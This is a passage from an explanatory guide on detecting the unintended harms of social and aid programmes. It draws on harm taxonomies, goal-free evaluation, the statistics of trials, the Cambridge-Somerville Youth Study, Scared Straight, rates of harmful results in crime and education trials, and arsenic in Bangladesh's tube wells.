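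Its list came from the public health researchers Lorenc and Oliver, who distinguish five kinds of harm. Direct harms are physical, such as injuries. Psychological harms include anxiety and shame. Equity harms widen the gap between better-off and worse-off people. Group and social harms arise when a programme singles people out or changes how they treat each other. Opportunity harms arise when a programme takes up time or money that could have done more good elsewhere. Opportunity harms count as harmful outcomes only when people lose something they would otherwise have had, such as the lessons missed by participants in a youth programme.

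Koch's team included an effect in its list of ten only if it had appeared in at least three articles, by three different groups of authors, covering three regions and three areas of aid. This rule excludes freak events, but also new effects. The first version of the list, from 2021, included effects of poor performance, such as several donors training the same people, who then collected several daily allowances. The evaluations contained 35 examples of poor-performance effects, all avoidable according to Green. In his 2024 book, Koch replaced this category with environmental damage. The other nine are backlash, conflict, migration and resettlement, prices, marginalisation, behaviour, negative spillover, governance and ripple effects (benefits that spread beyond the programme).

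The two lists sort the same cases quite differently.

| What happened | Lorenc and Oliver | Koch |
|---|---|---|
| Wells in Bangladesh replaced dirty surface water but exposed an estimated 40 million people to arsenic | Direct harm | No obvious place |
| Cash payments raised food prices in some Philippine villages, and more children in families without payments went hungry | Equity harm | Price effect |
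| Campaigns against obesity increased the stigma of people who have it | Psychological, or group and social, harm | Marginalisation |
| Local leaders gained support by attacking foreign-backed women's rights projects | Group and social harm | Backlash |

Koch's list covers politics, markets and migration well, but, as the first row shows, none of its ten headings would prompt someone planning a water project to test the water. Lorenc and Oliver's heading "direct harms" would prompt that immediately, but their headings are too broad to make a health planner think of food prices.

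In *Development of an overarching framework*, Stratil, Biallas and colleagues (2024) tried to produce a more comprehensive framework for public health, which they call CONSEQUENT. They started with an existing set of categories, sorted evidence into it and revised the categories wherever the evidence didn't fit, a method called best-fit framework synthesis. Like Koch, and unlike Lorenc and Oliver, they include good consequences as well as bad ones. CONSEQUENT is probably the best starting point for a health programme with a large evaluation budget. For a small grant, Lorenc and Oliver's five questions are more likely to be used, and an aid programme should add Koch's ten.

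### Hiding the aims from the evaluator

A checklist helps evaluators look for harms that someone has already thought of. In 1972, the philosopher Michael Scriven suggested a way to find others, which he called goal-free evaluation. He worried that evaluators who know a programme's aims look mainly for signs that it achieved them. In a goal-free evaluation, an intermediary removes the aims from the paperwork and deals with the programme's staff. The evaluator watches what happens, asks people what has changed in their lives, works out which changes the programme caused and compares them with what people need.

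James Ferguson's research on a failed aid project in Lesotho, described in Norad's study, illustrates the appeal of evaluating a project without knowing its aim. The planners built roads to help farmers sell cattle. Sales didn't rise, because people kept their cattle as savings, but remote communities became better connected and could gain influence in local politics. An evaluator who didn't know the aim would have had to ask people what the roads had done, whereas one who knew it might have counted only cattle sales and recorded a failure.

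One objection to withholding a programme's aims from evaluators is that they will substitute their own ideas of what matters. They may also guess the aims within a day, for example from a building full of school desks. A more serious problem for detecting harm is that evaluators will miss some effects unless they arrive with a theory of what to look for. Villagers whose new wells contained arsenic would probably have praised them, because arsenic has no taste and takes years to cause disease. Estimating the counterfactual also usually depends on measurements taken before the programme began, so someone must decide in advance what to measure.

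Funders can combine the two approaches by sending one interviewer who doesn't know the aims or the suspected harms, while the rest of the team checks for the harms on the list. If families keep mentioning something that isn't on it, the team can investigate before leaving.

### Two briefs for one grant

Suppose a foundation gives a charity 1.5 million dollars to serve free lunches for three years at 40 of a district's 100 primary schools. It hopes to bring more children into school. A typical brief for the evaluation might read:

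> Assess the relevance, effectiveness, efficiency and impact of the school meals programme, including any unintended effects, positive or negative. Visit a sample of participating schools, interview staff and review the charity's records. Submit a report of no more than 40 pages within eight weeks.

This technically meets the OECD criteria, but the evaluator will visit only schools that serve the meals and talk mostly to people who want them to continue. A foundation that had built a dark logic model first could attach a table like this one.

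| Possible harm | How it could happen | What to measure | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other schools lose pupils and funding | Parents move their children to schools with lunches | Enrolment each term | All 100 schools |
| Pupils get less teaching | Teachers cook and supervise | Minutes taught, on unannounced visits | Schools with and without meals |
| Food costs more for other families | The charity buys maize locally when it is scarce | Monthly prices | Markets near the schools and far away |
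| Children fall ill | Schools store food badly or cook with dirty water | Stomach illness recorded before and during the programme | Local clinics |

The brief itself could then read:

> Estimate how enrolment changed compared with what would have happened without the lunches, and answer every question in the attached table. Where you find no sign of harm, explain how you looked and how large an effect you could have missed. Before starting fieldwork, write down the steps by which the charity expected the lunches to increase enrolment, so that readers can tell intended effects from unintended ones. Spend at least a quarter of your fieldwork at schools without the lunches. Send one interviewer who has read neither the charity's plan nor the table to ask families what has changed in the past three years. Interview parents away from teachers and charity staff, and leave out details that would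 identify them. The charity has two weeks to correct factual errors in your draft, but it may not ask you to remove a finding.

The second brief would cost more, mainly because of the extra visits, but its cheapest question, about enrolment at the district's other 60 schools, might matter most. Suppose enrolment at the 40 schools rises from 12,000 to 14,000. An evaluator following the first brief would report an increase of a sixth. An evaluator following the second would also find that enrolment at the other 60 schools had fallen from 18,000 to 16,000, leaving the district's total unchanged at 30,000. The evaluator would still need figures from a similar district, because the total might have fallen without the lunches. If enrolment there had also stayed flat, the programme had probably just moved pupils between schools, and the children left behind in the other 60 might be worse off.

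## Using controlled trials to detect harm

Because professionals chose which teenagers joined the English youth programme, the cause of the extra pregnancies was in doubt. A controlled trial removes this doubt by choosing participants at random.

### How a lottery separates harm from bad luck

Suppose 1,000 pupils apply for the driving lessons described earlier, and the charity draws lots for 500 places. Two years later, 60 of the pupils who had lessons have crashed, compared with 40 of those who did not. Careless pupils were as likely to win a place as careful ones, so either the lessons caused some of the crashes or the draw happened to put more bad drivers in the lessons.

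An evaluator can calculate how often luck alone would produce a gap this large between the groups. If the lessons made no difference, the same 100 pupils would have crashed whichever group they were in. Dividing those 100 at random produces a split of 60 to 40 or worse, in either direction, between 4 and 5 per cent of the time. Researchers call this figure the p-value, and by convention call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 5 per cent. The evaluator would conclude that the lessons probably caused harm, but she could not say which pupils they harmed, since about 40 of the 60 who took lessons and crashed would have crashed anyway.

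This was a two-sided test, because she counted uneven splits in both directions. In a one-sided test she would ask only whether the lessons reduced crashes, and would count the draws that favoured the lessons at least as much as the real one did. More than 98 per cent of draws would, so she would report "no significant reduction in crashes". She would report the same if each group had had 50 crashes, so a funder could not tell a harmful programme from a useless one. A two-sided test costs more, because dividing the 5 per cent between benefit and harm means she needs about a quarter more pupils to have the same chance of confirming a benefit.

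A small trial can also miss a real harm. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the lessons raised the crash rate from 8 to 12 per cent, a trial with 500 pupils in each group would detect the increase only about half the time. A null result from a small trial is therefore poor evidence that a programme is safe.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

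The best-known trial to find harm was also the first randomized experiment in criminology. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, trace it to Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician who also taught social ethics. Cabot was appalled by research showing that 80 per cent of men who had been in a Massachusetts reformatory reoffended. He thought steady friendship with an adult could keep a boy out of trouble, and in 1935 he set up a study to test this, with 500,000 dollars from his foundation.

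A committee recruited boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class parts of Cambridge and Somerville, mostly through their schools. It chose similar numbers of "average" and "difficult" boys, so that taking part would not mark a boy as a future criminal. Psychologists rated each boy on 142 characteristics, including his health, his temper and his father's job, and sorted 650 boys into pairs who resembled each other. A coin toss then decided which boy in each pair would get a counsellor. The matching made the two groups similar on the traits the psychologists had rated, and the coin toss tended to balance the traits they had not.

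The staff did not follow this procedure perfectly. They kept brothers in the same group, which affected 40 boys, and they matched eight boys after the programme had begun. In 1942, when wartime petrol rationing made visits difficult, they dropped 72 pairs, leaving 506 boys. They chose which pairs to drop partly by how well the treated boys cooperated with their counsellors, which, if anything, would have made the remaining treated boys look better. However, a later check of 20 background measures found that the controls had a slight advantage on 19.

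Counselling ran from June 1939 to December 1945. On average, a boy stayed for five and a half years and saw his counsellor twice a month. Counsellors took boys on trips, tutored them in reading and arithmetic, encouraged them to go to church and summer camp, and advised their families. The control boys received none of this help.

Researchers found no significant effect on crime in 1948, when the participants were 14 to 22, or in 1956. Joan McCord, who had worked on the 1956 study, traced the men again from 1975, when most were in their forties. *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects* (McCord, 1978) reported that the treated men had done worse.

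| Follow-up | Outcome | Counselled | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Had appeared in court, out of 325 in each group | 96 | 92 |
| 1956 | Convicted of a serious crime, out of 253 in each group | 107 | 95 |
| 1975–76 | Two or more crimes, among men with a criminal record | 78% of 182 | 67% of 183 |
| 1975–76 | Signs of alcoholism in a questionnaire | 17% of 113 | 7% of 122 |
| 1975–76 | At least one stress-related illness, in the same questionnaire | 36% of 113 | 24% of 122 |

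The counselled men were also more likely to show signs of serious mental illness, to work in lower-status jobs, to find their work unsatisfying and to have died before 35. Yet about two thirds of them felt that the programme had helped them, according to NZ Skeptics, and most remembered their counsellors fondly. These results can both be true because a man can judge whether his counsellor was kind but cannot see how his life would have gone without one.

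### How strong the evidence is

The crime result is weaker than it first appears. McCord compared only the men who already had a criminal record, and counselling might have affected who got a record, so the coin toss no longer guarantees a fair comparison. The two groups were almost the same size, so the comparison can be redone for all the men. About 142 of the 253 counselled men (56 per cent) committed two or more crimes, against about 123 of the 253 controls (49 per cent). Chance would produce a gap that large roughly 9 per cent of the time. The figures for alcohol and illness come from a questionnaire, which McCord reported was returned by 54 per cent of counselled men and 60 per cent of controls. The men who did not reply may have been different.

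McCord also tested many outcomes. If a programme has no effect and researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5 per cent level, they have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. False alarms should show benefits as well as harms, but Welsh and colleagues list no outcome on which the counselled men did significantly better. This is evidence of real harm, but weaker evidence than seven unrelated bad results would be, because the outcomes are related. A man who drinks heavily is more likely to commit crimes, become ill and lose a good job.

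One way round the problem is to combine the outcomes. In an analysis first published in 1981 and reprinted in McCord (2009), McCord counted each man once, according to whether he had suffered any of a set of undesirable outcomes. She also compared each man with his own match, which she had not done in 1978, using the 241 pairs in which she had traced both men. She still concluded that the programme had done harm.

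The most recent follow-up, *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019), searched death records up to the end of 2017, by which time 446 of the 506 men had died. In the 235 pairs with full information, 220 counselled men and 210 controls were dead. A count of total deaths could hardly have shown much, because so few men were still alive. Age at death is more informative, and by that measure the counselled men's death rate was an estimated 18 per cent higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09).

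If the team had used a one-sided test for harm, the p-value would have been about 4.5 per cent, and the paper could have reported that counselling shortened lives. This is why researchers need to choose the test before they see the results.

Welsh and colleagues found no significant difference in early deaths either, although they counted deaths before 40 and McCord had used 35. In 28 pairs, one man had died before 40, and in 15 of those it was the counselled man. With so few deaths, the difference would have been significant only if the counselled man had died early in at least 20 of the 28 pairs. The estimated risk of early death was 15 per cent higher for counselled men, but the confidence interval runs from about half the controls' risk to nearly two and a half times their risk.

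The follow-up therefore neither confirms nor refutes McCord's finding on early death. Welsh and colleagues suggest that it "may have been a singular event", and other criminologists have suggested that the effect was weak to begin with. The follow-up did not cover drinking, mental illness or crime. On balance, the trial is good evidence that years of well-meant counselling did not help these boys and moderate evidence that it harmed them.

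### Why counselling might have harmed the boys

At first McCord found some support for explaining the harm by failed expectations, meaning that counsellors had raised hopes which adult life then disappointed. She later concluded that much of the harm had come from summer camp, where boys spent long stretches with little to do and tried to impress each other. Psychologists call this process deviancy training. For example, a boy boasts of stealing, the others laugh, and he learns that stealing wins friends. In *When interventions harm*, Dishion, McCord and Poulin (1999) combined the Cambridge-Somerville results with those of a second experiment and argued that bringing high-risk teenagers together can make them behave worse.

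The camp evidence is limited because counsellors chose which boys went, rather than assigning them at random. They may have sent the most troublesome ones, who would have got into trouble anyway. The wider theory that grouping antisocial young people makes them worse is also disputed. When other researchers pooled trials of group treatment for these young people, 17 of their 18 tests did not support it.

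McCord considered other explanations too. Boys might have come to depend on their counsellors and then lost them when the programme ended in 1945. Being picked for help might have led a boy to see himself as a problem, although the committee had included average boys to prevent that. Counsellors might have taught middle-class values that were of little use in a poor neighbourhood.

The trial cannot show which explanation is right, because the coin toss assigned boys to the programme as a whole. To measure the effect of the camps, the staff would have had to choose at random which of the counselled boys went to them.

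### Prison visits and gang outreach

The evidence against Scared Straight is stronger because researchers repeated the experiment. In the 1970s, men serving life sentences at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey began giving visiting teenagers graphic accounts of prison life, including rapes and murders, to frighten them out of crime. Other places copied the idea. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance summarises a review of ten randomized trials of such visits, run between 1967 and 1992, mostly with teenagers aged 15 to 17. Those who visited a prison later committed more offences than those who did not.

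Most of these trials were too small to prove much individually, so a systematic review, last updated in 2013, pooled the seven with usable figures. It found that the odds of a new offence were about 1.7 times as high among teenagers who made a visit as in the control groups. If 40 of every 100 teenagers would have offended again without a visit, about 53 would do so after one. The trials are old, and a modern programme might be gentler, but anyone running one should have to show that it is safe. The visits continued despite these results.

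Work with street gangs gives a similar warning, though the evidence is weaker. Before the 1970s, several American cities sent youth workers to befriend gang members and organise activities for them. Evaluators generally found that delinquency rose, because the activities gave the gang more reasons to meet and a stronger sense of being a group. Results from newer programmes are mixed. In one Boston programme, evaluators compared gangs that had outreach workers with similar gangs that didn't, and found more shootings both by and against the gangs with workers. The programme was carried out as planned, so poor delivery doesn't explain the result.

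The evaluators matched the gangs instead of assigning them at random, so outreach workers might have gone to the gangs that were closest to a feud. Random assignment would have helped only a little, since a city has a limited number of gangs and randomly dividing a few dozen can easily produce uneven groups. For a programme like this, a funder might reasonably start in a few places, watch shootings closely and expand only if they do not rise.

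### Designing a trial that could find harm

How long a trial should follow people depends on how the harm would happen. Crashes caused by early driving licences would appear within two or three years, but heart disease caused by a stressful life might take thirty. Researchers saw nothing alarming three years after the Cambridge-Somerville programme ended, or eleven years after. Few funders will pay for thirty years of research, but most could afford to make a long follow-up possible by recording every participant's full name, date and place of birth, and consent to a later search of official records. They need the same details for the control group, which is easy to forget because nobody is working with its members.

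McCord's success shows how useful good records are. By 1979 she had located records for 98 per cent of the men, helped by her careful filing and because 78 per cent still lived in Massachusetts. Court and death records covered nearly everyone, whereas the questionnaires reached only about half.

The funder must also decide which harms to name in advance. McCord (2003), in *Cures That Harm*, recommends measuring many parts of people's lives, because a programme can reduce crime while increasing drinking or mental illness. But measuring more outcomes produces more false alarms. A sensible compromise is to measure many outcomes, name two or three main harms from the dark logic model beforehand, and treat any other bad result as a reason for another study. For the driving lessons, the main harm would be crashes that injured someone. If evaluators also found that the pupils walked less, they would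 report it as a possible effect.

McCord warns that evaluators who rely on clients' gratitude will miss harm. Evaluators should ask participants and the control group the same questions, using interviewers who don't know which group each person was in. They should also interview parents or partners, who may notice changes that the participant doesn't, and people who dropped out. A pupil who left the driving course after a frightening lesson can tell them more about its harms than one who finished it.

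Medical trials often have an independent committee that sees the results while the trial is running and decides whether to stop it early. This is difficult because each look at the results is another chance of a false alarm. If the committee looks five times and stops whenever the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level, it will stop about 14 per cent of trials of programmes that have no effect. Committees therefore set a stricter standard for early looks, often a p-value below 0.1 per cent. Many require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, because continuing a harmful trial would injure more of its participants.

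In the driving lessons trial, the committee might look at the data every six months. It could agree beforehand to stop the lessons if the p-value for extra injury crashes fell below 1 per cent, and to investigate immediately if a pupil died. If it stopped the lessons, the evaluators should keep following both groups, because some of the harm might appear later.

No rule based on crime would have stopped the Cambridge-Somerville programme, because no clear difference in crime had appeared even by 1956. Earlier signs, such as whom the boys spent time with after camp, might have worked better. These signs are less certain, so they are a better reason to change part of a programme than to close it.

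### Recording adverse events

Medical researchers also look for harm by recording adverse events, which are bad things that happen to participants during a trial, whether or not the programme caused them. Staff do not have to judge the cause of each event, because researchers can compare the groups. If 30 people in one group end up in hospital and 12 in the other, the comparison shows whether the programme was probably responsible.

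Researchers who test counselling, teaching or advice record harms badly. *Recording harms in randomized controlled trials of behavior change interventions* (Papaioannou, Hamer-Kiwacz and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of the protocols, or written plans, of 151 such trials. The researchers gave no definition of a non-serious harm in 52 per cent of the protocols, and in another 25 per cent they used the standard definition from drug trials, "an untoward medical occurrence".

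That definition leaves out much of the harm such programmes can do. In some schools, giving selected pupils lessons in social and emotional skills led others to label them and led the pupils to pick up bad habits from one another. Neither harm is a medical occurrence. A Cambridge-Somerville counsellor using the definition would have recorded a broken arm at summer camp but not a new friendship with a boy who stole cars.

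The medical definition can also produce too many records. In a trial of exercise classes for people in their eighties, staff would have to write up every fall, infection and hospital stay, although most would have happened without the classes. This would take time they could spend looking for harms the classes might cause, such as strained joints or the embarrassment of not keeping up.

Papaioannou and colleagues think one reason for poor recording may be a mistaken belief that such programmes cannot hurt anyone. Rules on recording harm also grew out of drug regulation (Phillips and Cornelius 2025, *Trials special series*), and a new counselling programme does not normally need a regulator's approval. Researchers interviewed by Papaioannou's team said they found the subject complex and confusing.

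The same team then wrote guidance for these trials, RHABIT (Recording Harms in Behavioural change Intervention Trials), which the *BMJ* published in 2024. No regulator enforces it. The literature review behind it lists Lorenc and Oliver's five kinds of harm and adds three more: cultural, economic and environmental. It supports using a dark logic model to decide which of these are plausible for a given programme. Researchers should then focus on the most plausible and important harms, ask relatives and carers as well as participants, and use open interviews to find harms that the forms miss. A small charity could do most of this with a one-page form and a few extra conversations.

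CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomized trials that many medical journals ask authors to follow, covers what researchers publish. Under the 2025 version's item on harm, authors should report "all harms or unintended events in each group". EQUATOR Network's *Harms* explains that, for each group, authors should give the number of people at risk, the number who died, the number who withdrew because of harm, and the number who suffered at least one harmful event. They should also estimate the difference between the groups and say how precise the estimate is. If they checked for a harm systematically and found no cases, they should report that too.

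Authors should also keep harms they checked for in everyone separate from those that participants happened to mention, because people mention only some of what happens to them. They should not use a cut-off to decide which harms to report. A rule such as "we list events affecting at least 5 per cent of participants" would let them leave out something serious that happened to 4 per cent.

Older trial reports often lacked information on harm. In a sample of 133 reports published in six leading medical journals in 2006 and 2007, 27 per cent had no information on severe adverse events, and 48 per cent did not mention whether anyone had withdrawn because of one. Researchers who reanalysed the original data from six trials of the drug gabapentin found important harms that the published reports had left out. The rules on recording harm are strictest for drug trials like these, so reports on social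 programmes are unlikely to be better.

Even a complete report of a single trial can miss a rare harm. If none of 300 participants dies, the true death rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, because at that rate there would be a 5 per cent chance of no deaths among 300 people. Reviewers can detect rarer harms by combining trials, but only if the researchers in each trial counted harms in the same way.

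## Judging how often programmes do harm

The trials that McCord and others wrote about show that a programme can do harm, but not how often programmes do. Estimating a rate requires a large set of evaluations chosen without regard to their results. In *When crime prevention harms*, Welsh and Rocque (2014) assembled such a set from 15 systematic reviews published by the Campbell Collaboration, a research network that reviews social programmes and searches for unpublished studies as well as published ones. The reviews, on subjects from parent training to boot camps, covered 574 studies that compared crime among people in a programme with crime among people outside it.

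The studies gave 645 estimates of effects on crime. Of these, 232 (36 per cent) were significantly beneficial, 391 (60.6 per cent) were null and 22 (3.4 per cent) were significantly harmful. Each harmful estimate came from a different study, so Welsh and Rocque put the rate at about one study in 26, a risk they call rather small but by no means trivial.

The rate of harmful programmes could be lower than this rate of harmful results, because some of the 22 are probably false positives. It could also be higher, because some of the 391 null results probably come from programmes that caused harm that the studies missed.

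### False alarms

If none of the programmes had any effect, a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level would still flag about 5 per cent of the 645 estimates, half of them as beneficial and half as harmful. That would give about 16 harmful results, and there would be 22 or more by chance roughly 9 per cent of the time. By this calculation, the total of 22 is close to what chance would produce.

If no programme had any effect, chance would produce about 16 beneficial results and as many harmful ones. There were 232 beneficial results, so many of the programmes worked. A programme that reduces crime will seldom look harmful by chance. If nearly all the beneficial results were genuine, about 420 estimates came from programmes with no effect, and about 11 of those would look harmful by chance. Perhaps half of the 22 harmful results were then real. However, only three of the 22 studies assigned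 people at random. In the other 19, a court or prison may have sent its most troubled offenders to the programme, which would make it look harmful regardless of its effect.

The overall rate is therefore hard to interpret. It helps more to see where the harmful results fall.

| Kind of programme | Estimates | Beneficial | Harmful | Harmful by chance if none had any effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot camps | 43 | 4 | 5 | 1.1 |
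| Scared Straight prison visits | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Follow-up visits by police after family violence | 15 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Court-ordered treatment for domestic violence | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Custodial compared with non-custodial sentences | 27 | 11 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Drug treatment in prison | 55 | 27 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Drug courts | 154 | 71 | 5 | 3.9 |
| Anti-bullying programmes | 82 | 34 | 1 | 2.1 |
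| Seven other kinds, including mentoring | 251 | 83 | 0 | 6.3 |

Boot camps, which put offenders through military-style discipline, and drug courts, which supervise addicts' treatment, each had five harmful results. Chance would produce about that many for drug courts. Welsh and Rocque attribute the drug courts' harmful results to poor implementation, since drug courts cut reoffending by 12 per cent on average, but they accept that they cannot rule out sampling error where harmful results are a small share of the total.

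The harmful results for boot camps are harder to attribute to chance. If the camps had no effect, five or more harmful results would turn up about once in 200 tries. The chance of finding such a cluster in at least one of the 15 kinds of programme is higher, but still below one in ten. There were also four beneficial results, again more than chance would produce, so either some camps were much worse than others or some comparisons were unfair. In some studies of juvenile camps, the comparison group received drug counselling and schooling while the boys in the camp did physical exercise. If those boys would otherwise have had the counselling, the camp deprived them of something they needed, so a funder should ask what any new camp would replace.

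All seven estimates from the Scared Straight trials pointed towards harm, though only two were statistically significant. If the prison visits made no difference, all seven would point that way by chance only once in 128 times. A reviewer who counted only significant results would have missed most of this evidence.

Sorting programmes by other features is riskier. Of the 22 harmful programmes, 14 worked with people in groups, five individually and three both ways. Welsh and Rocque did not record how many of the harmless programmes used groups, so these counts cannot show whether group programmes do harm more often. The counts seem to fit the theory that offenders learn bad behaviour from each other, but peer influence is a poor explanation for the results of the five individual programmes, all of which treated adults.

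### Harms that a study misses

Suppose 40 per cent of young offenders reoffend without a programme and 45 per cent do so with it. A trial with 100 people in each group would show a statistically significant harm only about one time in nine. Evaluators would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the harm, the usual target for statistical power.

A small trial that detects a modest harm will exaggerate it. With 100 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant, so a trial that detected a true harm of about 5 points would overestimate it nearly threefold.

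The two kinds of error can together produce a plausible rate of harm and a list of harmful programmes that is mostly wrong. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 programmes, 50 raise reoffending from 40 to 45 per cent and 950 have no effect. If each were tested on 100 people in each group, about 5 of the harmful programmes would be flagged as harmful, along with about 24 of the ineffective ones. A reviewer would report that 2.9 per cent of programmes did harm, but five in six of the flagged programmes would have done none, and 45 of the 50 harmful ones would be missed.

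Even specialists sometimes treat a null result as evidence that a programme did no harm. The US Department of Education's Investing in Innovation Fund gave out 1.4 billion dollars between 2010 and 2016 and required grantees to pay for independent evaluations. In *Digging deeper into the i3 Grant evaluation*, Mohammed looked at results from 67 of the grants. One result was harmful and most were null, and Mohammed took the null results to mean that "we're not doing harm on the academic side". Mohammed also points out that 18 of the 67 evaluations could not support any conclusion about cause. Without those 18, the rate of harm is one in 49, and most of the 49 found only that any effect was too small for them to detect.

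*Federal Efforts Towards Investing in Innovation in Education Through the i3 Fund* (Goodson, McCormick and colleagues, 2024), the final review of the fund, found that 112 of 148 completed evaluations met the US Department of Education's standards of evidence. Only 39 grants had at least one positive effect on students and no negative ones. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news organisation, a few grants left students worse off.

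### A rate from education

The best comparison with the crime figures comes from two funders that publish every trial they pay for, whatever the result. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) covers 141 randomized trials of school programmes, 82 from the Education Endowment Foundation in England and 59 from a US federal agency, and uses one main outcome from each. Effects were significantly positive in 32 trials (23 per cent) and significantly negative in 4 (3 per cent). If none of the programmes had any effect, chance would have produced three or four significantly negative results.

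The two fields have almost the same rate of harmful results, and in both it is close to the rate of false alarms. A 5 per cent test tends to give a figure of this size in any field where most programmes do little and most studies are too small, so we cannot conclude that about 3 per cent of social programmes do harm.

These trials were too small, even though the typical one had more than 2,000 pupils. Evaluators often assign whole schools or classes, and pupils in the same school resemble each other, so an extra pupil adds less information than an extra school. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread), and the median trial had a 17 per cent chance of detecting an effect that size. Only nine trials had an 80 per cent chance. The smallest effect the average trial could reliably detect was 0.21 standard deviations, which is nearly what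 American pupils gain on a standard reading test between the fifth and sixth grades. If a programme set pupils back half a year in reading, such a trial would fail to detect the harm about two times in three.

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also calculated whether each trial's data fitted "no effect" or "a benefit" better, and "no effect" fitted better in 38 per cent of the trials. Some of those programmes may have done harm, because a harmful programme's data would also fit "no effect" better than "a benefit". The Education Endowment Foundation replied in *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?* that nearly nine in ten of its trials measure at least one other outcome, and that many of these are likely to show larger effects. Those other outcomes might also reveal harms, for example to pupils' confidence or behaviour, if somebody checks for them.

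### One bad result among many

Measuring more outcomes also makes programmes harder to judge, because a study with one harmful result may have several good ones. Of the 22 crime studies with a harmful result, 10 also reported null or beneficial effects on other outcomes. Welsh and Rocque warn that a single harmful effect does not show that a programme causes harm.

They left one such result out of their count. In an experiment with disruptive boys in Montréal, mothers in the treated group rated their sons as more delinquent three years after the programme than mothers in the comparison group did. Neither the teachers' ratings nor the boys' own answers showed this difference, and later follow-ups found no harm. The mothers may have learned to notice more, or the result may have been due to chance. Early measurements can also miss harm that appears later. The Hechinger Report describes a reading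 programme whose pupils were far ahead in first grade but behind similar pupils by fourth grade, although the later study had data on only a quarter of the children.

The way a reviewer counts harmful outcomes can change the reported rate tenfold. Andrews and Foulkes (2024), in *Debate*, report that a third of the high-quality studies of mental health lessons given to groups of pupils in school found at least one negative outcome, such as more anxiety or worse relationships with parents. About half of these outcomes appeared only in subgroups, such as younger pupils. Testing many outcomes and subgroups produces more false alarms, so a funder should not compare this figure with the 3 per cent from trials counted on one outcome each.

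Some of the subgroup results are more believable because they recurred across trials. Pupils who already had symptoms got worse in trials of both mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts. A funder should take this more seriously than a single bad result in an unexpected group.

### Results that nobody publishes

All these rates depend on whether reviewers can find the bad results. Publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish favourable findings and leave the rest unpublished, makes programmes look more effective and safer than they are.

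Of the 22 crime studies that found harm, 15 were dissertations or unpublished government reports, so a search of only journals and books would have found seven. This fits McCord's view that harmful results go unreported but doesn't prove it, since Welsh and Rocque don't say what share of the other 552 studies were unpublished. That share may also be high, because evaluations of prison programmes often end up as government reports, whatever they find.

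There are other reasons to believe McCord. She writes that editors may refuse a paper on a harmful programme because they see no constructive value in it. She also describes two kinds of crime prevention, court volunteers and healthy group activities, for which researchers designed attractive evaluations but never published the results. *Promoting Learning from Null or Negative Results in Prevention Science Trials* (Axford, Berry and colleagues, 2020) adds that investigators sometimes explain away such results by blaming the trial's design afterwards or by searching subgroups until something looks better.

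A funder can prevent this more easily than any reviewer, because it knows which evaluations it paid for. If it publishes all of them, as the two education funders do, readers can at least count the harmful results and compare that number with what chance alone would produce.

### What a funder may say about its own grants

Suppose a foundation has paid for 40 programmes for young offenders and evaluated 12, each with 100 people in the programme and 100 outside it. None of the 12 shows a significant rise in reoffending. The foundation can't conclude from this that its grants do no harm, because even if all 12 programmes had raised reoffending from 40 to 45 per cent, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of this result.

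If the programmes are alike and the evaluators measured reoffending in the same way, combining the 12 trials would put 1,200 people in each group and raise the chance of detecting that harm from one in nine to about seven in ten. The foundation would also have to say how it chose the 12, because the best-run grantees are often the most willing to be evaluated.

*CONSORT-SPI 2018 Explanation and Elaboration*, the CONSORT guidance for social and psychological trials, also asks researchers to state how they defined and measured unintended effects. A funder summarising its grants can do the same and add the range of effects its data allow. If reoffending in the 12 combined trials was one percentage point lower in the programmes than outside them, the foundation could fairly write:

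> We funded 40 programmes and evaluated 12, chosen at random. None of the 12 showed a statistically significant rise in reoffending within two years. Their combined results are consistent with anything from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 3. We did not measure drinking, mental health or effects on people outside the programmes, and we do not know whether the other 28 did harm. All 12 reports are on our website.

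## Tracing harm to people outside the programme

A foundation that admits it did not measure effects outside its programmes could try to measure them. Economists call an effect on people a programme did not serve a spillover. Spillovers are hard to detect because nobody keeps a list of the people affected and nobody planned a comparison group. Usually the best evaluators can hope for is a natural experiment, in which an accident of nature or policy exposes some people to a programme's effects and spares similar people, much as a lottery would. Duflo and Pande used the slope of India's rivers in this way to study dams.

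### Arsenic in the wells of Bangladesh

Until the 1970s most people in rural Bangladesh drank from ponds and rivers, and many children died of diarrhoea. UNICEF and the government began sinking tube wells, narrow pipes with a hand pump that bring up water from underground. This water carried far fewer germs, and families paid for millions more wells themselves. By the 1990s more than nine in ten people drank groundwater. Most of them had never been enrolled in a programme, so programme records would not have shown that they later fell ill.

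The sediment under much of Bangladesh contains natural arsenic, which routine water tests did not check for. The first warning came from India, where in 1983 K. C. Saha, a dermatologist in Calcutta, recognised arsenic poisoning in villagers with dark patches and hard lumps on their skin. Some of his later patients came from Bangladesh. Bangladeshi officials confirmed arsenic in well water in 1993, about twenty years after the programme began. At the end of the decade, the British Geological Survey and the government tested some 3,500 wells across most of the country, and more than a quarter of the shallow ones exceeded the national limit of 50 micrograms per litre.

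The survey estimated that about 35 million people were exposed above the national limit and 57 million above the stricter World Health Organization guideline of 10 micrograms. The commonly cited figure of 40 million lies between the two.

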